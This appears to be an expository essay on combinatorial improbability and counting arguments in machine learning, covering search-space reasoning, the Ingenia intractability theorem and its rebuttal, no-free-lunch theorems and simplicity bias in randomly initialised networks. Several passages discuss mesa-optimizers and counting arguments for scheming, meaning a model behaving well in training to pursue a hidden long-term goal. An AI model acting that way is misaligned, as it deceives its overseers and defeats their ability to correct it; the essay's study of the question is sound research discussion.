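# Combinatorial improbability arguments and what gradient descent finds

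## The argument from a vast search space, and the terms needed to judge it

Someone making a combinatorial improbability argument counts the possible arrangements of something, estimates how few have a certain property, and concludes that no realistic process will arrive at one of those few. In artificial intelligence, the arrangements are the possible neural networks and the process is training. The conclusion is that training will not produce a certain ability or kind of internal mechanism, because networks that have it are a tiny fraction of all possible networks. An argument of this kind is a search-space argument. In the closely related counting argument, the proponent claims that one outcome is more likely than another because it can occur in more ways.

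The reasoning is older than machine learning. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares it with the creationist argument that proteins cannot have arisen without a designer because hardly any of the possible amino acid sequences work. Creationists put the odds at figures such as one in 10⁷⁷ or one in 10¹⁵⁰. In computing, the phrase "combinatorial explosion" goes back to Lighthill, who argued in 1973 that the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows so fast that it cancels the benefit of faster computers. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) says such observations contributed to the first "AI winter", a period of lost confidence in the field. Lighthill was writing about programs that search through possible answers, such as the steps of a proof, whereas the newer arguments concern the search through possible networks during training.

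### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers encoding an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into numbers encoding an answer. Through many layers, it multiplies the numbers by weights, adds them up and transforms the results nonlinearly. The weights are also called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The network's function is the complete rule that pairs each possible input with an output. The parameter-function map, which links each setting of the weights to the function it produces, is many-to-one because a great many settings give the same function.

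Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start from random values and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when the correct labels get a low probability. A computer then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly, and changes the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

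new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this from the new position, often many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small batch of the data at each step.

Low loss on the training data does not determine what a network will do on other inputs. If ten points lie on a straight line, the line fits them, but so do infinitely many curves that pass through all ten and leave the line in between. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, and a bias towards functions with short descriptions is a simplicity bias. A learner needs some bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) includes, for comparison, a learner with none, which picks uniformly at random from all the functions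 that fit its training examples exactly. There were 2⁶⁴ such functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, and the learner performed no better than random guessing.

### The argument in steps, and its targets

With these terms in hand, the search-space argument looks like this, where X stands for whatever its proponent doubts that training can produce:

1. The space of possible networks is enormous.
2. The fraction of that space with property X is minute.
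3. Training finds a network as if by chance.
4. So training will not produce a network with X.

Step 1 is true. A network with a billion weights, each a 16-bit number, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Step 2 is also true of almost any X worth arguing about, even plain competence at predicting text. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) puts the chance of drawing the equivalent of one small trained language model at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Since that model exists anyway, the first two steps are not enough to establish the conclusion. It also depends on step 3, which treats training as guess and check, meaning drawing random weights until a network fits the training data.

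People have used the argument against claims that AI systems will develop new capabilities, internal goals or mesa-optimizers. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the main published case about capabilities in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They say they have proved that building systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their formal argument about the difficulty of learning is more elaborate than the four steps, but Gyges regards it as essentially a counting argument. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies, among other things, that any actual learning method has inductive biases, which may suit the task even where a blind search would be hopeless.

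The argument can also be used against the idea that networks have internal goals. A network with a goal would need to represent some state of affairs and choose its outputs to bring that state about, and such complex machinery is unlikely to be found by chance. This argument has some merit. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), one commenter grants that networks with random weights certainly cannot plan far ahead or deceive anyone, and that counting is, other things equal, evidence against their having such abilities.

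The term mesa-optimizer comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer was the optimizer. Gradient descent searches through weights for a low loss, so it is an optimizer, which the paper calls the base optimizer. If it produces a network that itself runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective the network searches by (its mesa-objective) may differ from the loss. The paper offers evolution as a loose analogy. Evolution selects for reproductive success, and most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics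 that selection has tuned. Human brains also weigh options and pursue ends, and some people pursue ends that lead them to have no children.

A mesa-optimizer looks like a good candidate for a search-space argument because it needs several parts at once. It has to represent the options, score them, and act on the scores. Random weights will almost never supply all three parts.

### Rare among all networks, common among the good ones

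"The chance that a network has property X" can mean the chance for a network with random weights or the chance for a network that performs well on its training data. These two probabilities can differ by any amount. The second is the relevant one for anything people build, since nobody deploys a network that failed to learn.

Take a task that random networks almost never solve. Suppose the chance that a random network solves it and has X is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while the chance that it solves it and lacks X is 10⁻¹⁰¹⁰. Both numbers are negligible. Someone drawing networks at random would need on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts before one succeeded. But given that a draw has succeeded, the chance that it has X is

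10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ (10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰¹⁰) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.9999999999

Only about one successful network in ten billion would lack X. If the two starting figures were swapped, only about one successful network in ten billion would have X, although networks with X would still be extremely rare in the whole space. The rarity of X in the whole space is therefore compatible with a successful network almost certainly having X or almost certainly lacking it, depending on the ratio of the two figures.

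The same point follows from Bayes' rule. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) write P(f) for the chance that a network with random weights computes the function f. If f fits the training data S, the chance that a random network computes f, given that it fits S, is P(f) ÷ P(S), where P(S) is the total chance that a random network fits S. P(S) may be extremely small, but it is the same for every function that fits, so it cancels when we compare two such functions. The commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay applies this to planning and deception, arguing that anyone asking about a powerful AI has already assumed that training produced those abilities despite the odds, so the odds are no longer evidence against them.

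For mesa-optimizers, the ratio has to compare settings of the weights that search with settings that do not. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Two networks can compute the same function, one by searching and the other by looking up stored answers, so a count of functions would not capture this difference.

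The ratio also depends on the task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network can succeed without search, and the extra machinery would only make networks that search rarer. They contrast this with a long and complicated maze. Writing down every turn of the route takes a lot of information, while a general procedure for solving any maze is fairly short, even if it looks more elaborate. A training method with a strong enough simplicity bias might then favour the network that searches, even if it trains on only that one maze. Whether real training behaves this way is an empirical question.

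So far the successful networks have come from random draws. Mingard and colleagues observe that engineers do not normally train networks that way, and they define another quantity, the chance that a particular optimizer ends at f. The optimizer can change the odds of X by a factor that cannot be inferred from the size of the space. Suppose gradient descent favours successful networks without X by a factor of a million, compared with random drawing. In the worked example, the odds in favour of X drop from 10¹⁰ to 1 down to 10⁴ to 1, and X remains close to certain. If the factor is 10¹² instead, the odds become 1 to 100 and X is rare.

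In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant gives a biological example. Of all the DNA strings that would grow into an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or some other thinking tissue. Yet a selection process that reliably produces legs turned out to be quite possible. Another participant puts the probability that a superintelligence is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ if its weights are random, perhaps 20% if developers build it from a model trained on a large body of existing data, and perhaps 50% after the further training that shapes its behaviour. The participant says these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone can fully accept that friendly systems are a tiny fraction of the possibilities and still put the chance of getting one at 50%.

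### Two separate faults in step 3

The claim that training finds a network as if by chance can be wrong even if training were guess and check, depending on what the proponent has counted. A count of possible functions does not give the probability that a random draw of weights will produce a particular one, because some functions occupy far more of the weight space than others. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the map from weights to functions is uneven in this way. Teney and colleagues (2024) report in *Neural Redshift* that random sampling in weight space generally yields functions likely to generalize.

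Hubinger explains why simple functions get the larger share of the search space with an exercise in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Some data points lie on a line, and a learner could either learn the line or memorize the points. Many different programs implement the line, since anyone can take the shortest one and pad it with comments that change nothing. It is therefore a mistake to argue that memorizing programs must be more numerous because they can do anything away from the points while the line has only one implementation. Unused weights are a similar kind of padding in networks. Scherlis and Belrose found that in one set of digit images several pixel positions are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting how the network handles the images. A solution that leaves more of its weights free can be produced by more settings of the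 weights.

The argument's other fault is that it treats gradient descent as a random draw. A lock with 100 two-way switches that opens for only one setting can take up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, about 10³⁰, to open by blind guessing. If a dial shows how many switches are right, someone can flip each switch in turn, keep the flip if the dial goes up, and undo it if the dial goes down. The lock then opens after testing at most 100 switches, even though the space is the same size. Gradient descent has something like the dial, since the slope of the loss gives the direction to move each weight at every step. Gyges makes the corresponding point about evolution. The protein for seeing green would be extremely improbable if it had to arise from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the protein for seeing red, and a short series of changes can turn one into the other.

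The two faults matter to a rebuttal for different reasons. Unequal shares affect which successful network a random draw is likely to give, but in the worked example, finding one would still take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. The slope of the loss explains how training reaches a successful network at all. Scherlis and Belrose similarly say that the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space, while the optimizer lowers the loss.

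Step 3 can still be defended, because without the dial, the lock would again take 10³⁰ attempts to open. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem as reachability. Gradient descent moves by small local steps, so it can miss a network that would perform very well if all the networks around it perform badly. They think this could matter especially for mesa-optimizers, because much of the search machinery might have to be in place before it improves performance. This is a much better objection than the bare count, and it depends on the shape of the loss around the solution, which experiments can investigate.

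Rebutting the search-space argument does not make X likely. Guerzhoy says that finding the flaw in an impossibility proof does not prove the opposite, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-like AI to be inevitable. Someone who expects training to produce internal goals or mesa-optimizers still has to give a reason to think that networks with them are common among successful networks, or that gradient descent favours them. The same applies to counting arguments for scheming (behaving well in training as a means to a different, long-term goal), which start from the large number of goals that could motivate it.

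## Attempts to prove from the count that learning must fail

An early search-space argument seemed to rule out protein folding, which was already known to happen. A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape before it works, and in 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how many shapes such a chain could take. In a common version of the calculation, the chain has 100 links and each can sit in three positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. A chain that tried 10¹³ shapes a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all. Real proteins often fold in seconds or less, so Levinthal concluded only that they do not search for their shape at random.

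In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that a protein would need very little guidance to fold. In their model, a link has slightly more energy in a wrong position than in the right one, and the difference is roughly a few times the energy of thermal jostling. Suppose the difference is twice that thermal energy. Each wrong position is then e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as likely as the right one, so a link with two wrong positions is right 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.135) of the time, or about 79% instead of 33%. The chance that all 100 links are right at once is 0.787¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 25 billion instead of 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷. A chain that makes billions of small moves a second reaches that arrangement in seconds.

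The energy penalty leaves every shape in the space, but it responds to each link separately, like the dial on the lock with 100 switches. Anyone who wants to use the count against machine learning therefore has to show that training gets no guidance of this kind, or that no guidance could be enough.

### A theorem meant to cover every learning method

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning must fail to produce human-like AI. Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with the desired behaviour exists, and that this program may run quickly. They doubt only that Ingenia can find it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model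 Skepticism*, therefore classifies the argument as one about learnability, separate from claims that machines could never compute or represent what people do.

The authors call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of up to n binary digits, and a behaviour is another string. In each situation only some behaviours are human-like. If there are 16 possible behaviours and 4 of them are acceptable, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. Ingenia draws examples of situations paired with behaviours, and has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for which

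chance of acceptable behaviour ≥ chance level + ε

The margin ε may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, and its probability of success may shrink within the same limit. These requirements are deliberately weak, so that a proof that Ingenia fails would apply even more strongly to real engineers.

Their result, the "Ingenia theorem", is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. They prove it by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to their problem would also give a fast solution to a problem already known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program gets every label right,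 or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is hard despite the gulf between the two cases. The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
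3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples. Do this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

"Hard" here means NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem is conditional on that belief.

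Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could make the pieces and join them efficiently, they would have an efficient way of making the whole.

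According to Gyges, the original paper puts the number of possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation at about 10²⁷⁰, which is roughly the number of strings of 900 binary digits, one for each second. Gyges takes this figure to be the core of the paper's case, but it is only an illustration, and the reduction does not use it. The figure would not be enough by itself to show that learning must fail. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ versions, yet a program can learn from a few examples to tell light pictures from dark ones. The number of situations makes learning impossible only if the learner has to encounter each one separately. Guerzhoy finds a similar assumption implicit in the original paper, which seems to treat language models like n-gram models, the older programs that predict the next word from a table of short word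 sequences.

### Where the proof fails

Guerzhoy's reply to the theorem, published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original had appeared, begins by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no one can train a network to label those photographs, but engineers did so in 2012. To address the possibility that they were lucky with a problem that really is intractable, Guerzhoy also substitutes the task of deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

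The error is that the proof uses D in two different senses. In the definition of AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often people meet each situation and what they do in it. In the reduction, D is whatever data the Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains, and the appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". A method that learns well from human behaviour may be useless on those other data, in which case step 2 yields nothing. Human behaviour is also very far from arbitrary. If the situations are photographs, they have the structure of natural images, and if the behaviours are chess moves, nearly all of them obey the rules of chess.

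The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from any data. In that case, as Guerzhoy says, the problem has the wrong name, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples. The theorem then shows that every fast learning method fails on some data. The paper's claim about AI requires every fast method to fail on human behaviour in particular. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of making a list of logical conditions all true at once. SAT is hard in general but easy when no condition involves more than two variables, so nobody can call a particular list hard without examining it.

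Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently, which presumably include human behaviour. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows endless data that no human would produce, including strings of gibberish. It also allows distributions generated by cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn the pattern. No one has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

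A defender could say that it does, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function. Guerzhoy has several answers. The written working is also behaviour, and a learner that sees it may find the task much easier. Hiding the working or a secret key from the learner can make prediction impossible, but only in an uninteresting way. Most of the complicated algorithms that people actually carry out exist as published code, which could be in the training data. One can add that other people cannot predict the output of a secret code either, so an AI that failed to do so would be no less human-like.

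This defence faces a further difficulty because Ingenia's program only has to beat chance on average. It could guess blindly at all the cryptography and still pass by doing well elsewhere. In conversation, a random string is almost never an acceptable reply, so a program that replied acceptably one time in a hundred would be far above chance. Chatbots do much better than that. The authors attribute apparent successes to weak tests, but a test would have to be extraordinarily weak for random strings to pass as conversation.

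Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can easily be fixed. A theorem about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of "human-like", and nobody has one. It would also have to account for inductive bias. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image, are thought to be easy to train on photographs because that design suits natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy notes that leaving out inductive bias is not the mistake in the published proof, since a proof about arbitrary data can ignore it. The omission becomes a problem in a proof of the narrower claim about human behaviour. Existing proofs of limits on gradient methods specify the function to be learned, as with certain parity problems.

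The authors' claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI fails for the same reason. Ingenia's perfect data make the task easier than the real one, but the need to handle arbitrary data may make it far harder. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as situations get longer. The authors accept that small cases may be solvable, and NP-hardness alone does not determine the length at which the computation becomes impractical.

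In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. If the physical world produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either the standard belief about hard problems is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the broad claim in the original abstract that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable. It has less force against the theorem itself, which is about learning from samples of behaviour, because evolution had no record of human conversations to learn from.

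### Averaging over every possible problem

The idea that learning from arbitrary data is hopeless has a purer form in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Readers often take them to mean that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with a bowl of oatmeal. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN, and 128 possible prediction rules. Each of the 128 rules has the same record over the eight histories:

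| Wrong predictions out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

The average is one and a half mistakes in three, the same as guessing. A rule that predicts tomorrow will resemble today does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite.

The result also holds for sorting things into classes. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A learner has seen six kinds and knows which of them were tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which gives four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Its average error on the unseen bowls is again one half, the same as if it had seen no examples.

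The average gives every possible history or labelling equal weight, which is a very strong assumption. After two tasty breakfasts, the histories TTT and TTN have the same weight, so the past carries no information about the third day, as with tosses of a fair coin. It is unsurprising that no algorithm learns under this assumption, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald remark, can be seen as stating outright that learning is impossible.

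They accept that no algorithm can learn well from data alone in every possible situation, because any rule that goes mechanically from data to conclusions has an inductive bias, and in some situations the bias will be wrong. But they deny that this leaves standard methods without a justification, because many of those methods also use a model supplied by the user, a set of candidate answers that embodies some assumption about the problem. One such method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Learning theorists can prove guarantees about how close it comes to the best candidate in the model, and can show that it is better than picking the candidate with the most mistakes. These guarantees are relative to the model, so if the model contains no good answer, the method will not find one.

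An engineer who trains a neural network makes assumptions of this kind by choosing an architecture and an optimizer. Whether they suit the data depends on what the world is like, which an average over all logically possible worlds cannot show. Gyges points out that the problems people want to solve are not random draws from the set of all problems, and that many of them resemble each other. Guerzhoy likewise says that showing that learning fails in our universe requires evidence about our universe.

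### Four-digit addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope construct a deliberately bad argument that networks should always overfit, meaning that they fit their training data and fail on everything else. According to this argument, a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are many more ways to overfit and we should expect training to produce a network that does. They use it to parody a similar argument about scheming, but people once took the reasoning seriously. A popular textbook from 2006 warned that almost all curves that fit a set of data points exactly are useless for predicting new ones. Before deep learning took off, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit.

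Their test case is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 choices for each number, which makes 10⁸ possible questions, and the answers run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function from questions to answers can pair any question with any answer, so the number of functions is

19,999^(10⁸) ≈ 10^(430,100,828)

The network trains on 992 examples, each of which fixes the answer to one question. The answers to the other 99,999,008 questions remain open, so about 10^(430,096,561) functions agree with all the examples. The examples reduce the exponent by only 4,267.

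Very few of these functions are any good at addition. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the fraction that gets more than half of the unseen questions right, but it was too small for their software. Logarithms give a close estimate. A function picked at random from those that fit has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each unseen question. Write N for the number of unseen questions, roughly 10⁸. There are about 2^N ways to choose which half of them are right, and the chance that any such half is all right is 1 in 19,999^(N/2). The fraction is therefore about

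2^N ÷ 19,999^(N/2) ≈ 10^(−185,000,000)

Networks do learn to add, as Belrose and Pope point out, citing 2022 experiments by Ethan Caballero and colleagues. Nobody would ever see this if training picked at random from the functions that fit the examples. Belrose and Pope do not give the accuracy, but the argument hardly depends on it. Under random picking, a network should get about 0.005% of the unseen questions right, and the chance of getting even 1% right is around 10^(−1,900,000).

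Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to answer the objection that the bad functions are irrelevant because networks cannot represent them. The experimenters trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. So networks that overfit badly exist, but ordinary training does not find them. Belrose and Pope also report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, provided that the engineer adjusts the starting weights and step size to the width. The counting argument implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad.

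The addition example shows that training is not like a uniform draw from all the functions that fit the data, so the number of bad functions is not evidence of how likely training is to produce one. A commenter under the essay gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all conceivable values for its bias are wrong, but a guess of about 0.6 will very probably be close, because the possible values are not equally likely. Another commenter replies that counting is still a legitimate way to reason about probability if you weight each case by its probability. That is correct, but the result then depends mostly on the weights, which a bare count does not supply.

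The example does not refute every argument that begins by counting. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them, because its answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For a network, giving every function equal probability makes successful addition almost impossible. Giving every setting of the weights equal probability might not, because a function as regular as addition might be produced by enough settings to outweigh those that produce bad functions.

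## What networks with random weights compute

The probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes a function f depends on the parameter-function map and on the distribution the weights are drawn from, such as the one engineers use for starting values. Someone who estimates this probability just by counting functions is assuming that P(f) is the same for every f. Researchers can test this assumption on a small enough network by drawing random weights and checking which functions the network computes.

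### Ten billion random networks

Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran this test in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 binary digits, one output for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

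Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than 1 in 10¹⁸. The frequencies fit a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one makes up about 1% of all draws. If the rule holds for every function, the probabilities of the most and least likely functions differ by 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰, but the measured part is enough to rule out equal probabilities.

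The common functions had short descriptions. The ideal measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the list. A list of 128 zeros has a very short program, while most lists have none much shorter than the list itself. No method can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers used Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated pieces. If K(f) is the complexity measured in this way, then

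P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every additional 10 bits of description lower the ceiling on P(f) by a factor of about 1,000.

Kamal Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived this bound for a wide class of input-output maps. The map must have a short description, and many inputs must lead to the same output. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The bound implies that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones are simple, though other simple functions may be very unlikely. It does not prove that a network is biased; the evidence for that comes from the sampling. The correlation also held when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and when they sampled a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs.

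### Weakening the bias

Random networks favour simple functions, and trained networks generalize, but the first need not cause the second. A better test is to change the bias towards simple functions and see whether generalization changes too. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) does this through the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum. With the most common choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the size of the random weights hardly affects the bias. With tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, larger weights push a deep network into a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs.

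The researchers used the seven-input functions again, with ten layers of 40 tanh units, and raised the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. Even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity K, which is roughly 2ᴷ. At a standard deviation of 1, P(f) falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels this growth, so a random network is about as likely to have one level of complexity as another. If P(f) fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

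To see the effect on learning, the researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the chaotic networks generalized much worse. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the networks with smaller weights typically learned functions simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both generalized badly.

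The same researchers also discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded some limit. A learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the data made proportionally more errors as the limit rose. For the network with the strong bias, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference. The higher limit allowed vastly more bad functions, but the network hardly ever learned them.

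Changing the size of the starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins, so the experiment does not isolate P(f) perfectly. However, Mingard, Rees and colleagues could predict the main trends in the trained networks' complexity from random sampling and the data alone. They also found that larger starting weights and more layers worsened generalization on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Those problems were too big for the full calculation, so the evidence that the same mechanism operates there is that the results resemble those from the small problem.

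### How the architecture sets the preferred complexity

The tanh result suggests that simplicity bias comes from particular design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested many such choices by drawing random weights and plotting the network's output over a grid of two-dimensional inputs as a greyscale picture. Jagged pictures contain more high frequencies than smooth ones, so they used the average frequency to measure the function's complexity. The table below gives their main findings. In the table, "bias" means a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum, not inductive bias.

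| Simpler functions | No effect | More complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Number of units in a layer | Other activations, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
| Layer normalization (rescaling a layer's signals to a standard range) | | More layers |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | | Multiplying signals together, as in attention |

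The effect of depth and weight size depends on the activation function. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size, while in tanh and sine networks greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice because it did not generalize.

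A bias towards simplicity can also be wrong for a task. The researchers trained networks to take a list of whole numbers and tell whether the remainder of their sum after division by M was in the lower half of its range. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers adjusted the scale of their signals, and the harder versions needed a larger scale. Networks with certain other activations failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the task helped but was not enough.

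Large language models combine components from both sides of the table. To see which side dominates, Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2, an early language model, and had it continue from a single random token (a word or piece of a word). Across 1,000 draws, the 100-token sequences were fairly repetitive and compressible, and swapping the activation function changed their complexity much as it did in the small networks. This is evidence that the bias exists in language models too, but these repetitive sequences are very different from what a trained model produces.

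The researchers suggest that ReLU, normalization and residual connections became popular because people kept the architectures that worked on real data. If so, networks fit real problems partly because engineers had already searched for architectures that do, and a calculation of the odds for one training run leaves out that earlier search.

### A count of redundant weights

A small network can illustrate why random weights favour simple functions. It has 20 binary inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units, and no biases, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden units have 2,000 incoming weights and 100 outgoing weights, so the network has 3²¹⁰⁰ possible weight settings, or about 10¹⁰⁰².

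Now take a function that five units, all different from one another, are enough to compute. A network will compute it if:

- five of its units have the right incoming weights, which fixes 5 × 20 = 100 weights;
- those five units have the right outgoing weights, which fixes 5 more;
- the other 95 units have outgoing weights of zero, which fixes 95 more.

That makes 200 weights. The remaining 1,900 lead into units that have no effect on the output, so they can take any value. The chance that all 200 come out right is 3⁻²⁰⁰, and the five units can occupy 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 ≈ 9 × 10⁹ different sets of places, so

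P(f) ≥ 9 × 10⁹ × 3⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶

This is a little under 10⁻⁸⁵, or about the chance of tossing 284 heads in a row (284 bits). The true figure may be higher, since other settings might compute the same function.

If all the Boolean functions of 20 inputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁵⁶⁵³. Part of the difference arises because the network has only 10¹⁰⁰² settings, so it cannot compute most of those functions. But the redundancy also makes some of the functions it can compute far more likely than others. If a function needs all 100 units, each with one exact set of weights, only the order of the units can vary. There are 100! ≈ 10¹⁵⁸ orders, so the function has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁴⁴. The function that needs five units is more than 10⁷⁵⁰ times as likely, even though every setting of the weights has the same probability.

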